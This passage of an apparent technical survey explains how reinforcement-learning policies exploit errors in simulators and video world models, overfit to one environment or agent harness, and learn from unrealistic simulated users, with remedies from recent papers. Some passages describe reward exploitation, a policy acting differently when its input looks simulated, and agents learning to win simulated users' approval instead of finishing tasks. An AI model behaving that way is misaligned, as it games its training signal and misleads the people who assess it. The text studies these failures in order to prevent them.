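If training uses one randomly drawn simulator, the policy learns the pull that suits that simulator's drawer and scores 100% in simulation. It scores 80% on the full mix of drawers, where the best available policy would score 85%, so the simulated score is 15 points above the true optimum. With two simulators, half of all random pairs contain one drawer of each kind, and training picks the medium pull, which scores 85%. The other pairs contain two drawers of the same kind and still give 100%, so the average simulated score falls to 92.5% and the bias to 7.5 points.

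The proof that the bias is never negative is short. Let J(θ) be the average return of policy θ over all possible simulators, Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n simulators that training uses, and θ* the truly best policy. Training picks the policy with the highest Ĵₙ, which must score at least as high as θ* on the same simulators. Averaging over all possible draws gives

E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] ≥ E[ Ĵₙ(θ*) ] = J(θ*)

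Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected overestimate cannot grow as n increases. Their algorithm estimates a related quantity to decide when to stop training. It samples a set of simulators and estimates how much better a policy optimised for that set would perform on it than the current candidate. If the difference is large, the candidate has overfitted to the simulators it trained in. Policies trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pendulum on a cart on real hardware, after training only in simulation.

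This method assumes that the simulators are sampled independently and that reality is another sample from the same distribution. If every simulator models the drawer as perfectly rigid, averaging over more of them doesn't reduce that error.

The calculation with 100 policies also assumes that the errors of different policies are independent. Successive policies in RL resemble each other, so their errors do too. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the winner of 100 looks only about 4 points better than it is. But RL takes thousands of small steps towards a higher simulated score instead of drawing candidates at random, so it can follow a systematic error much further than any random sample would reach. The figure of 12.5 points therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the result of a real training run.

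### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, compared RL in two learned simulators, both video world models. One was trained on 6 hours of human demonstrations, which consist mainly of successful attempts. The other was trained on 30 hours of autonomous play. A vision-language model proposed tasks from images of the table, and a version of π0.5 attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. The proposals deliberately included odd wordings, which made the robot's behaviour more varied. The resulting data contained many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

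To separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount, the team also trained a video model on only 6 hours of play. They measured how much its predictions differed visually from recorded clips, so lower scores are better. Play data did better than demonstrations on missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080) and on sliding objects (0.077 against 0.090). On successful attempts the scores were 0.082 and 0.084, so a test on those alone would have shown almost no difference. Video models trained on human data tended to drift towards outcomes common in that data, and their most frequent mistake was to show a success where the real attempt had failed.

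The team then ran RL inside the video models, starting from policies trained on 5 to 10 demonstrations. The tasks included taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. These policies turn random noise into a movement. RL left the original policy frozen and trained a small network to choose the noise. Another network provided the reward by estimating how far the task had progressed. The team tested each checkpoint 20 times on the real robot.

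RL in the play-trained model raised real-world success by up to 65%, though the paper describes this figure in one place as a gain over the policy before RL and in another as a gain over RL in the demonstration-trained model. The improved policies also handled starting positions they had never practised and learned to recover from mistakes, for example by scooping up an object. RL in the demonstration-trained model produced smaller improvements. It became unstable as the policy exploited cases where the model showed a failure as a success, and real-world success fell.

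The comparison is good evidence that a simulator's data can determine whether RL helps, but it doesn't fully isolate the reason. The full play dataset was five times as large as the demonstration dataset, so quantity may explain part of the difference. With 20 attempts per checkpoint, a 20-point change can also be due to chance.

*PlayWorld* reports in its appendix that, in several runs with the demonstration-trained or other baseline models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high simulated reward. These policies still often worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy learned both useful and spurious behavior, and that the spurious behavior had little effect because the situations that triggered it never arose in reality. Exploitation in simulated videos is therefore not enough to show that real performance has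 fallen.

Yin and colleagues also found that policies could get worse with prolonged fine-tuning even as their simulated results improved, especially when they kept returning to a narrow set of high-reward situations. Small errors in depth or contact change which attempts the video model counts as successes. Once a policy succeeds on most attempts that are easy both in simulation and in reality, much of the remaining simulated gain may come from attempts that succeed only in the video model. In the speed-and-grip example, too, real gains come first and harmful trade-offs later. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping early based on real tests, or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

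### Repairing the simulator

If a policy exploits an error, its failures in reality show where the error is. Sommer and Schilling used such failures to correct the world model that produced the self-attaching cube. Their planner, RP1, starts with a blank sequence of actions and revises it eight times, using the world model's prediction of where each version will lead. They ran the trained planner in the target environment and collected 3,600 episodes, including its failures. They then retrained the world model on an equal mix of these episodes and the original data, and retrained the planner afterward.

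They did this for two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks because the cube often starts close enough to its goal. The table therefore also shows the planner's gain as a share of the remaining 44 percentage points.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible gain before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
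| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Retraining made false grasps much less common in LeWorldModel but didn't eliminate exploitation. A second round of retraining helped PLDM, whose score on the validation tasks rose from 83.25% to 90.33%, but not LeWorldModel, which went from 93.00% to 92.75%. A new planner can also find errors that the old one never reached. The target environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, so the results show that the method can make a world model match its target more closely, but not whether it would work on a physical robot.

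Other methods repeat this correction throughout training. World-VLA-Loop, which *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes, feeds the updated policy's attempts back into a world model that predicts the next frames and whether the attempt succeeds. *WorldSample* (2026) trains on a real robot and adds generated experience to each attempt. It averaged 82% success on five real tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, a method for RL on real robots, and 69% for WMPO, which runs RL in a video model. The generated experience helped mainly by getting more learning out of each real attempt, so the result is only indirect evidence that real data prevents exploitation.

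New data from the real task may be expensive or dangerous to collect. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes instead showing people two simulated outcomes and asking which is more realistic. Most people can't steer a robot expertly, but they can see that an object has passed through a wall. The question has to be about realism because a person asked which attempt was better at reaching the exit of a maze might prefer the one that went through the wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

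The world model learns from these choices through the probabilities p(A) and p(B) it assigns to the two outcomes. For a single step, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the model gives probability 0.3 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, the predicted chance that a person prefers stopping is one third. When the person does prefer stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

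Each comparison carries little information. A world model trained on randomly chosen comparisons needed about a million labels to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW instead trains several copies of the world model and generates comparisons mostly from situations where the copies' predictions differ. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for random comparisons. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, random comparisons raised a trained world model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

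These results are a test of principle. A program with access to the true rules, rather than people, supplied every label. The environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the world model's accuracy without training a policy in it. RENEW's effect on real performance therefore remains untested, because a more accurate world model can still rank the worse of two policies higher.

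### Keeping training away from the errors

Developers can also leave the errors in place and give the policy less reason to exploit them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two established methods that do this using a measure of the world model's uncertainty. MOPO lowers the predicted return where copies of the world model disagree, and MOReL ends a simulated attempt when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Both discourage the policy from relying on predictions based on little data, but they also discourage it from finding good behaviour where data is scarce.

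Disagreement among the copies can miss an error they all share. If they were all trained only on successful grasps, they may all confidently predict that a bad grasp will work. The reliability of disagreement also varies by setting. In two control tasks with continuous states, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random when training used two candidates per comparison.

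Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, measure unreliability directly. They replayed recorded actions in a video world model, compared its predictions with what the cameras had really shown, and trained a network to predict the size of the mismatch. The comparison covered visual features, depth, motion and image quality. During RL, this network gives each stretch of simulated video a score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

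R̂ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3, a success worth 1 counts as 0.97 if H is 0.1 and as 0.76 if H is 0.8, so a doubtful success still gets a reward, but a smaller one than a believable success.

Chen and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, RL with the penalty raised its average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. Two methods without the penalty reached 56.8% and 60.9%; the second was a simplified version of *WoVR* (2026) with a fixed world model. RL in an imperfect world model therefore helped even without the penalty, which added about 3 points over the better of these two methods. Some of those 3 points may be selection bias, because Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks after comparing results on that group. On a real robot, success rose from 27 of 40 attempts before RL to 32 of 40 after it, a difference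 that could easily be due to chance.

The best penalty strength varied between the three groups of tasks. Learning was slowest in all three with a weak penalty (α = 0.1). A moderate penalty (0.3) worked best in two groups, and the full penalty (1) worked best in the third, where errors accumulated most. A penalty that is too strong discards experience that looks odd but is still informative.

Limiting the policy's actions is a cruder precaution, and it can fail. In RP1, Sommer and Schilling kept every planned action within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated average so that plans would stay where the world model had data. The planner still exploited the false grasps, because movements within that limit can still miss a cube.

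Shorter simulated attempts leave less time for errors to accumulate. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a reversal can be no larger than ε times the square of the effective horizon. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the horizon from 100 steps to 10 and this limit by a factor of 100. The highest possible return also falls tenfold, so the limit falls by about a factor of ten relative to that return. With ε = 0.001, the exact limit falls from 9% of the maximum return to about 0.9%.

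A low discount factor γ makes distant rewards almost disappear from the return. With γ = 0.9, opening a drawer at step 40 contributes only 0.016, compared with 0.68 at γ = 0.99. RL may then produce a policy that earns a small immediate reward instead of one that opens the drawer.

A developer can keep the long task but simulate less of it by starting attempts from recorded moments partway through. *WoVR* does this with selected keyframes, so its world model has to predict fewer steps in a row. If an attempt ends before the task does, the training method has to estimate the remaining rewards, and RL can exploit errors in that estimate too. COMBO, another method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe, therefore constrains the estimates for situations and actions outside the recorded data. Starting from recorded moments also limits what the policy can practise. If no recording shows the gripper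 slipping off the handle, a simulated attempt of only a few steps may be too short to teach the robot how to recover.

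## Overfitting to a single training environment

Suppose a simulator contains a single kitchen drawer and reproduces it perfectly, including its weight, its friction and the height of its handle, 80 cm above the floor. During RL, a robot can learn to reach for that height without looking for the handle. It would open the real version of this drawer every time, but in a kitchen with lower drawers it would miss the handle because the simulator, though accurate, contained too few drawers.

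Environment overfitting means learning habits that work in the training environment, even where it is accurate, but fail in others. It differs from model exploitation, in which the policy relies on the simulator's errors. Running the policy in a physical copy of a simulated kitchen would show the difference. If the policy relied on a simulated cube sticking to a gripper that missed it, it would fail in the copy, because a real cube doesn't stick. A policy that had only overfitted would still work there but would fail in a different kitchen.

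Formally, the two causes overlap. If the robot's job covers many kitchens, J_real is an average over all of them, and a simulator with one drawer can rank two policies in the wrong order, as can one with faulty physics. But the two causes need different fixes, and this robot needs a simulator with more drawers rather than better physics.

### A habit that stays in the simulator

Overfitting to a simulator doesn't always make a policy perform worse on the real robot. For example, a policy might learn during RL to yank drawers open when the camera image looks simulated, but still pull carefully when it looks real. It has overfitted, because yanking would fail on drawers that stick. But on the real robot it behaves exactly as the supervised policy did, so RL has raised J_sim without changing J_real.

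In *CHART* (2026), RL taught a search agent to send several queries at once, which saves time and often finds more. This habit depended on the agent's harness, the software around a language-model agent, and particularly on the system prompt. The agent searched in parallel on 91% of turns under the training harness, 45% under other harnesses with instructions to search in parallel, and 2% under harnesses without them. Because the habit was useful, most of the gain disappeared when the prompt changed. If the habit had been harmful, the same dependence would have protected users from it.

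That protection would last only as long as the policy could distinguish the simulator from the real world. Developers try hard to make simulators look real, and a more photorealistic one could remove the cue that had kept the policy from repeating a bad habit in the real world.

### How a policy comes to depend on a cue

A small model shows how the dependence develops. An agent must decide whether to call a search tool. Let x be 1 if the question needs a search and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if the prompt contains some superficial cue, such as a particular phrase. The agent calls the tool with probability

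p = σ(−2 + ux + vc), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights u and v start at zero, so at first the agent calls the tool 12% of the time, whatever the question.

In the training environment, the phrase happens to appear exactly when a search is needed, so x and c are always equal. Whenever a tool call earns an above-average reward, RL raises u in proportion to x and v in proportion to c, so the two weights grow together. When both reach 3, the agent calls the tool for 98% of the questions that need it.

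The cue may also be easier to detect than the need. If the network's internal signal for the cue is three times as strong as its signal for the need, the cue's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect. The cue then contributes nine times as much as the need, which is nine tenths of what the agent has learned.

| Question | Tool calls if both signals are equally strong | Tool calls if the cue's signal is three times as strong |
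|---|---|---|
| Search needed, cue present | 98% | 98% |
| No search needed, no cue | 12% | 12% |
| Search needed, no cue | 73% | 20% |
| No search needed, cue present | 73% | 97% |

Only the first two rows occur in training, and the two agents behave identically on them. They therefore earn the same reward, and the second agent is not penalised for relying on the phrase. Their training scores could differ only if the environment also contained questions like those in the last two rows.

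*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested this mechanism by adding cues to synthetic environments with factual questions and maths problems. During training, the cues correlated strongly with a particular tool but had no bearing on whether the task required it. When the cue later appeared in tasks that didn't need the tool, unnecessary calls rose by up to 39%. The shortcut formed only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably. This fits the model above, since a tool call has to be rewarded before RL can strengthen its link to a cue.

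The same experiments also tested adding the missing penalty. A language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent received a reward based on that judgment. This removed most of the cue-driven calls and preserved task performance.

### From game levels to harnesses

Researchers first studied the problem systematically in video games, where they had usually tested agents on the same levels used for training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically, so that agents could be tested on levels they had never played. It found overfitting even after training on thousands of levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported that when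 the coin was moved, trained agents often ran past it to the end.

A language-model agent can overfit to its harness, just as an agent can overfit to a fixed level. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT, 2026) describes three forms of this problem. In format overfitting, the agent gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and under another protocol the software can't parse many of its calls. In context overfitting, the agent relies on the order in which the harness arranges the earlier conversation. In control-flow overfitting, the training harness always signals when to reflect and when to stop, so the agent may fail to plan when a simpler harness leaves those decisions to it.

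Even a trivial change to an agent's input can greatly reduce its success rate. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reversed the order of the fields in the page data given to a web agent trained in one harness. The reversal removed no information, but it changed the agent's preferred action in about half of all states, and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

Imitation can also make an agent overfit to one harness. In *Orchard* (2026), coding agents trained on recorded attempts solved 53.5–57.9% of problems in the harness that produced the recordings and 19.0–28.0% in another. A supervised policy may therefore depend on its harness before RL begins. A sharp drop in a new harness shows that the agent has overfitted, but RL has made the agent worse there only if it solves fewer problems in that harness than it did before RL.

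Further training can also reverse such a drop. In another experiment in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, the trained agent at first did worse in a new harness, even though the harness offered additional useful actions. After more training in that harness, the agent became the best in the comparison.

### How much carries over to other environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents performed, before and after RL, in environments they hadn't trained in. The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five text-based environments: a shopping site (WebShop), a quiz with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained each agent in one environment and tested it in all five.

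| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.32 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.44 points |

On average, RL in one environment slightly improved performance in the others. Scores fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment, but only three fell by more than 5 points. The largest gain in a new environment came from training the 7B model on SearchQA, which raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Xi and colleagues found that an untrained agent tended to paste the shopper's whole instruction into the search box, while one trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

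The largest fall was also on WebShop, where the 7B model's score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. Further training in BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of an agent already trained on TextCraft, from 38.30 to 23.0.

Dependence on the lists is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The 3B model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. A direct test would be to train the 7B model in a version of BabyAI without the lists.

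Even when an agent trains in only one environment, the choice of environment matters. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents kept more of their ability in other environments when the one they trained in had more information to sift through and required more planning.

The length of training matters too. Fei and colleagues tracked a robot policy during RL training with Flow-SDE, an algorithm for models that turn random noise into movements. They tested the policy in simulation under the training conditions and under visual, semantic and execution changes. Success under the changed conditions rose at first, then fell late in training.

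To look for the cause, Fei and colleagues replaced the estimates of the critic, a network that predicts how much reward to expect from a given situation, with zero. RL uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, so a critic that has memorised the training scenes can mislead the policy. At a similar level of success under the training conditions, the policy trained without the estimates did better under changed conditions. This suggests the critic is at least part of the cause. With a different critic, which also learned to predict what would happen next, there was no late fall in the first 500 steps.

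The late drop in performance didn't erase the gains from RL. In the main results, π0.5 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts under changed conditions after supervised training and in 49.3% after RL with Flow-SDE.

### Training in several harnesses

The usual remedy is to vary the training environment. Domain randomisation changes details of the simulator at random, such as friction or lighting, so that the policy gains little by memorising any one value. Muratore and colleagues, for example, trained robots under randomly drawn masses and delays. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes training in several harnesses as a form of domain randomisation. KwaiKAT varied how the agent calls tools, how much of the history it sees and how closely the harness guides it. Software tests determined the reward, so the same task could run in any harness without changing what counted as success.

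Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a harness into five parts (the system prompt, the tools, the format of the tools' results, the handling of past conversation and the workflow) and made three versions of each, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. For example, the tools had normal, similar or meaningless names, and the two altered versions also included useless extra tools.

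For training, Bai and colleagues chose 18 harnesses in which each version of a part appeared six times and each pair of versions from different parts appeared twice. They ran 300 steps of RL in these harnesses and, for comparison, 300 steps in a single plain one. The tests used 18 other combinations and Claude Code, a commercial harness outside the set of 243. With GRPO as the algorithm, the average success rates on three benchmarks were:

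| Model | Training | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before RL | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL in one harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL in 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Before RL | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | RL in one harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | RL in 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, RL in one harness usually improved scores in Claude Code too, but overfitting made the gains smaller than those from RL in 18 harnesses. They report 12 results for agents trained in one harness and tested in Claude Code, covering two models, three benchmarks and two RL algorithms. Only two results were below the model's score before RL, each by about a point.

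Training in a variety of harnesses barely lowered performance in the original one. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 59.8% in the original harness after training in that harness alone and 59.6% after training in 18.

The advantage of training in many harnesses depends partly on which single harness it is compared with. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses. The best of these runs used a harness with distracting tools, a compressed history and compulsory planning, and it reached 36.1% in Claude Code, close to the 37.2% for 18 harnesses. One demanding harness may therefore prepare an agent for Claude Code almost as well as 18 do. On the 18 unseen combinations, though, training in many harnesses still scored about 5 points higher than this run.

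Training in all 243 harnesses worked less well than training in the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. This is likely because each harness got less training. With 16 tasks per step, 300 steps give 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, or about 267 for each of 18 harnesses but only 20 for each of 243. The choice of harnesses also mattered. On one benchmark, training in 18 randomly picked harnesses led to 47.9% success on the unseen combinations, compared with 52.8% for the balanced set.

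In *CHART*, parallel search still depended on the prompt after training on a fixed mixture of prompts. This may be because an agent that repeatedly sees the same prompts can learn a separate response to each. *CHART* proposes rotating the same pool of prompts during training.

Developers can also avoid the problem by deploying the agent in the harness it trained in. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) improves the harness during RL and ships the model and harness together. A second model rewrites the agent's tools and the scripts that run automatically around them, and keeps changes that improve training. On three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the resulting agents outscored agents trained with ordinary GRPO by 9.8, 12.6 and 6.4 points. Removing the new tools and scripts at deployment lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. The method suits a company that controls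 the final product, but an agent released for others to build on will run in harnesses its developers never saw.

### Adding faults on purpose

Most training environments are more reliable than the real world. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), Meituan's LongCat team reports making simulated users ambiguous or unpredictable during RL, and making tools fail or return incomplete results. Training began with mild faults and moved on to harder ones as the agent learned to cope. The team kept every task solvable.

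| Benchmark | Supervised policy | RL without faults | RL with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with faults | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with faults | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

RL in the fault-free environment widened the gap between VitaBench scores with and without faults from 3.7 points to 15.3, a clear sign of overfitting to that environment. The score with faults still doubled, so performance didn't fall. Adding faults to the training raised that score by a further 7.2 points and didn't reduce the score without faults. These benchmark results are weak evidence about kinds of failure that the team didn't think to include.

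Practice with obstacles can also change how an agent works. *Harness-S* (2026) trains an agent using related harnesses, then tests it in the original one. When the agent couldn't run the usual software tests, it wrote its own checks in 48.5% of cases, compared with 13.3% after ordinary GRPO. These figures don't show whether its code was correct.

An agent can learn to work around a broken tool, but only if the workaround still earns the reward. Accidental faults that corrupt the reward can damage training. KwaiKAT checked a sample of early training attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one sandbox failure. Some bugs caused correct work to fail its tests or incorrect work to pass. After repairs cut the error rate to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

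### Which kind of variety helps most

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on more problems of one kind with training on more kinds of problem, keeping the total number of problems fixed. One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 problems that required writing a program to match given examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds: writing such programs, predicting a program's output, working out which input had produced an output, and finding inputs that made a test fail.

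The copy trained on four kinds of problem did better on maths benchmarks, which neither copy had trained for. On coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Unlike the other copy, it did not overfit to easy coding questions and get worse at medium ones. The four kinds of problem teach different skills, so the maths results may reflect broader practice as well as weaker dependence on one format.

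He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. They measured error as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted the curve

L = K D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the quantity they increased, K is a constant, and L∞ is the error that remains however large D becomes. A larger exponent α means that more data helps more. For Qwen3-8B on maths and coding, doubling D had these effects:

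| Doubled quantity | α | Cut in the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tried, although the exponents varied. The benefits also depended on each other. Adding tasks made almost no difference when there were few environments.

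The results depended on what counted as a new environment. In other areas, He and colleagues could separate new worlds, such as a different code repository or website, from structural changes within one world, such as different tools or rules. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for structural changes, and 0.07 for changes to content alone, such as a new problem in the same repository and harness.

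A second experiment kept the number of software environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one world with 8 variants of each of 8 worlds. Success in unseen worlds rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

The best choice can depend on price. He et al. estimate that a synthetic environment costs $4.10 and a synthetic task $0.18. Structural changes and new tasks have similar exponents, so within one world, new tasks are usually the better buy. They estimate that new worlds remain worthwhile up to roughly $40 each, but a real code repository with working tests may cost more.

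### When variety misses the real difference

Varying the training environment only stops a model from relying on the features that are varied. Even if a program randomises the friction and colour of a simulated drawer a million times, a robot can still learn to reach for 80 cm if the handle is always there.

The same problem may have affected the robot that Fei and colleagues trained on simulated demonstrations, which never succeeded in the real world before RL. Their simulator varied backgrounds, objects and positions by preset rules, but they argue that such rules rarely reproduce real disturbances.

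Replacing too much real data with synthetic data can also lower performance. He and colleagues tested this while holding the total amount of data constant. Performance fell 5% below that of training on real data alone when there were about 9 synthetic environments, 3 synthetic tasks, or 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real one. They suggest that more of the environments can be synthetic because a computer has to run their code, which exposes many errors.

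Too much variety in training can also make a policy worse if the policy can't tell which setting it is in and the training mix differs from the real one. In the earlier example of a robot with three ways to pull a drawer, a hard pull opens every stiff drawer, while a medium pull opens 85% of both stiff and loose ones. Suppose all the drawers in the robot's real workplace are stiff, and the supervised policy has learned the hard pull from people who work there. If RL uses an equal mix of stiff and loose drawers, the robot will learn to favour the medium pull, and its success rate in the workplace will fall from 100% to 85%. A robot that can feel the resistance and adjust its pull avoids this trade-off.

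A developer training a customer-service agent can give simulated customers thousands of names, moods and requests, but if the same language model plays all of them, they may all be equally cooperative.

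## Simulated users and practice partners

A simulator for a customer-service agent can copy a company's records exactly and still be inaccurate, because the customer's replies are also part of how the environment responds to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and groups user replies with web pages and terminal output as things a text-based world model can predict.

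People are harder to simulate than physical objects such as drawers because no equation describes their behavior. Developers instead prompt a language model to play a person or train one on records of real people. But people adjust to whoever they are talking to, so records of conversations with one agent don't reliably show how people would talk to another. People also know things the agent doesn't, above all what they want. Part of the agent's job is to find that out, and it gets no practice at this if the simulated customer explains everything in the first message.

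### Optimal among copies, poor with people

The easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the policy. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against copies of itself, a method known as self-play. Chess suits self-play because one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy that does well against the best possible opponent does at least as well against anyone weaker, so a human opponent's mistakes cannot hurt it. In a cooperative task, though, both partners share one score, and a policy that relies on a perfect partner can fail with an ordinary one.

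Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. An agent that fetches its own ingredients delivers 6 soups with any partner. If it leaves onions on a particular counter and the partner collects them there, the pair delivers 10. If the partner ignores the counter, the onions pile up and the pair delivers only 2. Suppose people use the counter 20% of the time:

| Agent's habit | Soups with a copy of itself | Soups with people |
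|---|---|---|
| Fetching its own ingredients | 6 | 6 |
| Leaving onions on the counter | 10 | 3.6 |

In self-play, the partner's behavior changes along with the agent's. Once both copies use the counter more than half the time, using it scores higher than fetching, and RL reinforces it until they always do it. The training score then rises from 6 to 10, while the score with people falls from 6 to 3.6. This can happen even if the simulated kitchen is perfectly accurate, because the only error is in the partner.

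Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with each other but much worse with a model that imitated human players. Agents that had practised with a human model did better than the self-play agents with the imitation model and, by a smaller margin, with real people. The experiment is evidence for the mechanism, but because the self-play agents learned from scratch, it does not show reinforcement learning making a supervised policy worse.

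Copies that practice by talking to each other can also invent their own language. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained bots on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then used RL to improve their deals. When both bots learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, a problem researchers call language drift. The reward depended only on the deal, not on whether the messages were in English. If repeating "ball" three times comes to mean "I want three balls", a copy trained alongside the speaker still responds to it correctly.

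Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by freezing one of the bots and mixing in further supervised training on human dialogues. This kept the language human, but the frozen bot still didn't behave like a person. RL taught the other bot to bargain harder, which worked well on the frozen bot. People walked away without a deal more often than the frozen bot did, even though that earned them nothing.

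The board game Diplomacy combines both difficulties, because its seven players compete but can't win without cooperating. An earlier agent trained purely by self-play had learned a style of play that didn't fit with agents based on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) first trained a policy to imitate people. During self-play, they then penalised every simulated player for moving away from that policy, as measured by KL divergence. This kept both the agent and its opponents human-like, so the agent practised against moves that people might make. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the agent each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

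### How simulated customers differ from real ones

A language model playing a customer often resembles the agent it talks to, because developers usually train both to be helpful, clear and polite. In the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were unambiguous. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers.

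More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into a 100-point index. The best of the 31 simulated users scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a small test on 50 tasks, the team gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings about how people behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

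Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report an even larger difference. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4–84.4% of conversations, depending on which of three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same human figure with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the difference may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

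Training with easy simulated customers makes an agent worse when a useful habit earns no reward. For example, confirming which order to cancel before cancelling it avoids mistakes with customers who are vague or change their minds. But if every simulated customer gives the order number at the start, confirming only makes the conversation longer, so RL does nothing to preserve the habit.

Simulated users can also reward bad behaviour. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that they tend to agree with an agent's errors, so RL can train the agent to win their approval instead of completing the task, which is a form of model exploitation.

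A realistic simulated customer wouldn't solve every problem, because the grading can be wrong too. In the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the attempts that failed the automatic check. They considered 33% of the attempts that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same RL algorithm and the same two language models as judges. They varied only the simulated user, basing every version on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

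The plain role-player was a model prompted with a summary of the user's goal and instructions to act like a person. Another version opened each conversation with a real user's message. A third also adopted randomly chosen personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fitted simulator, the team instead trained the model to reproduce what people had written in about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models.

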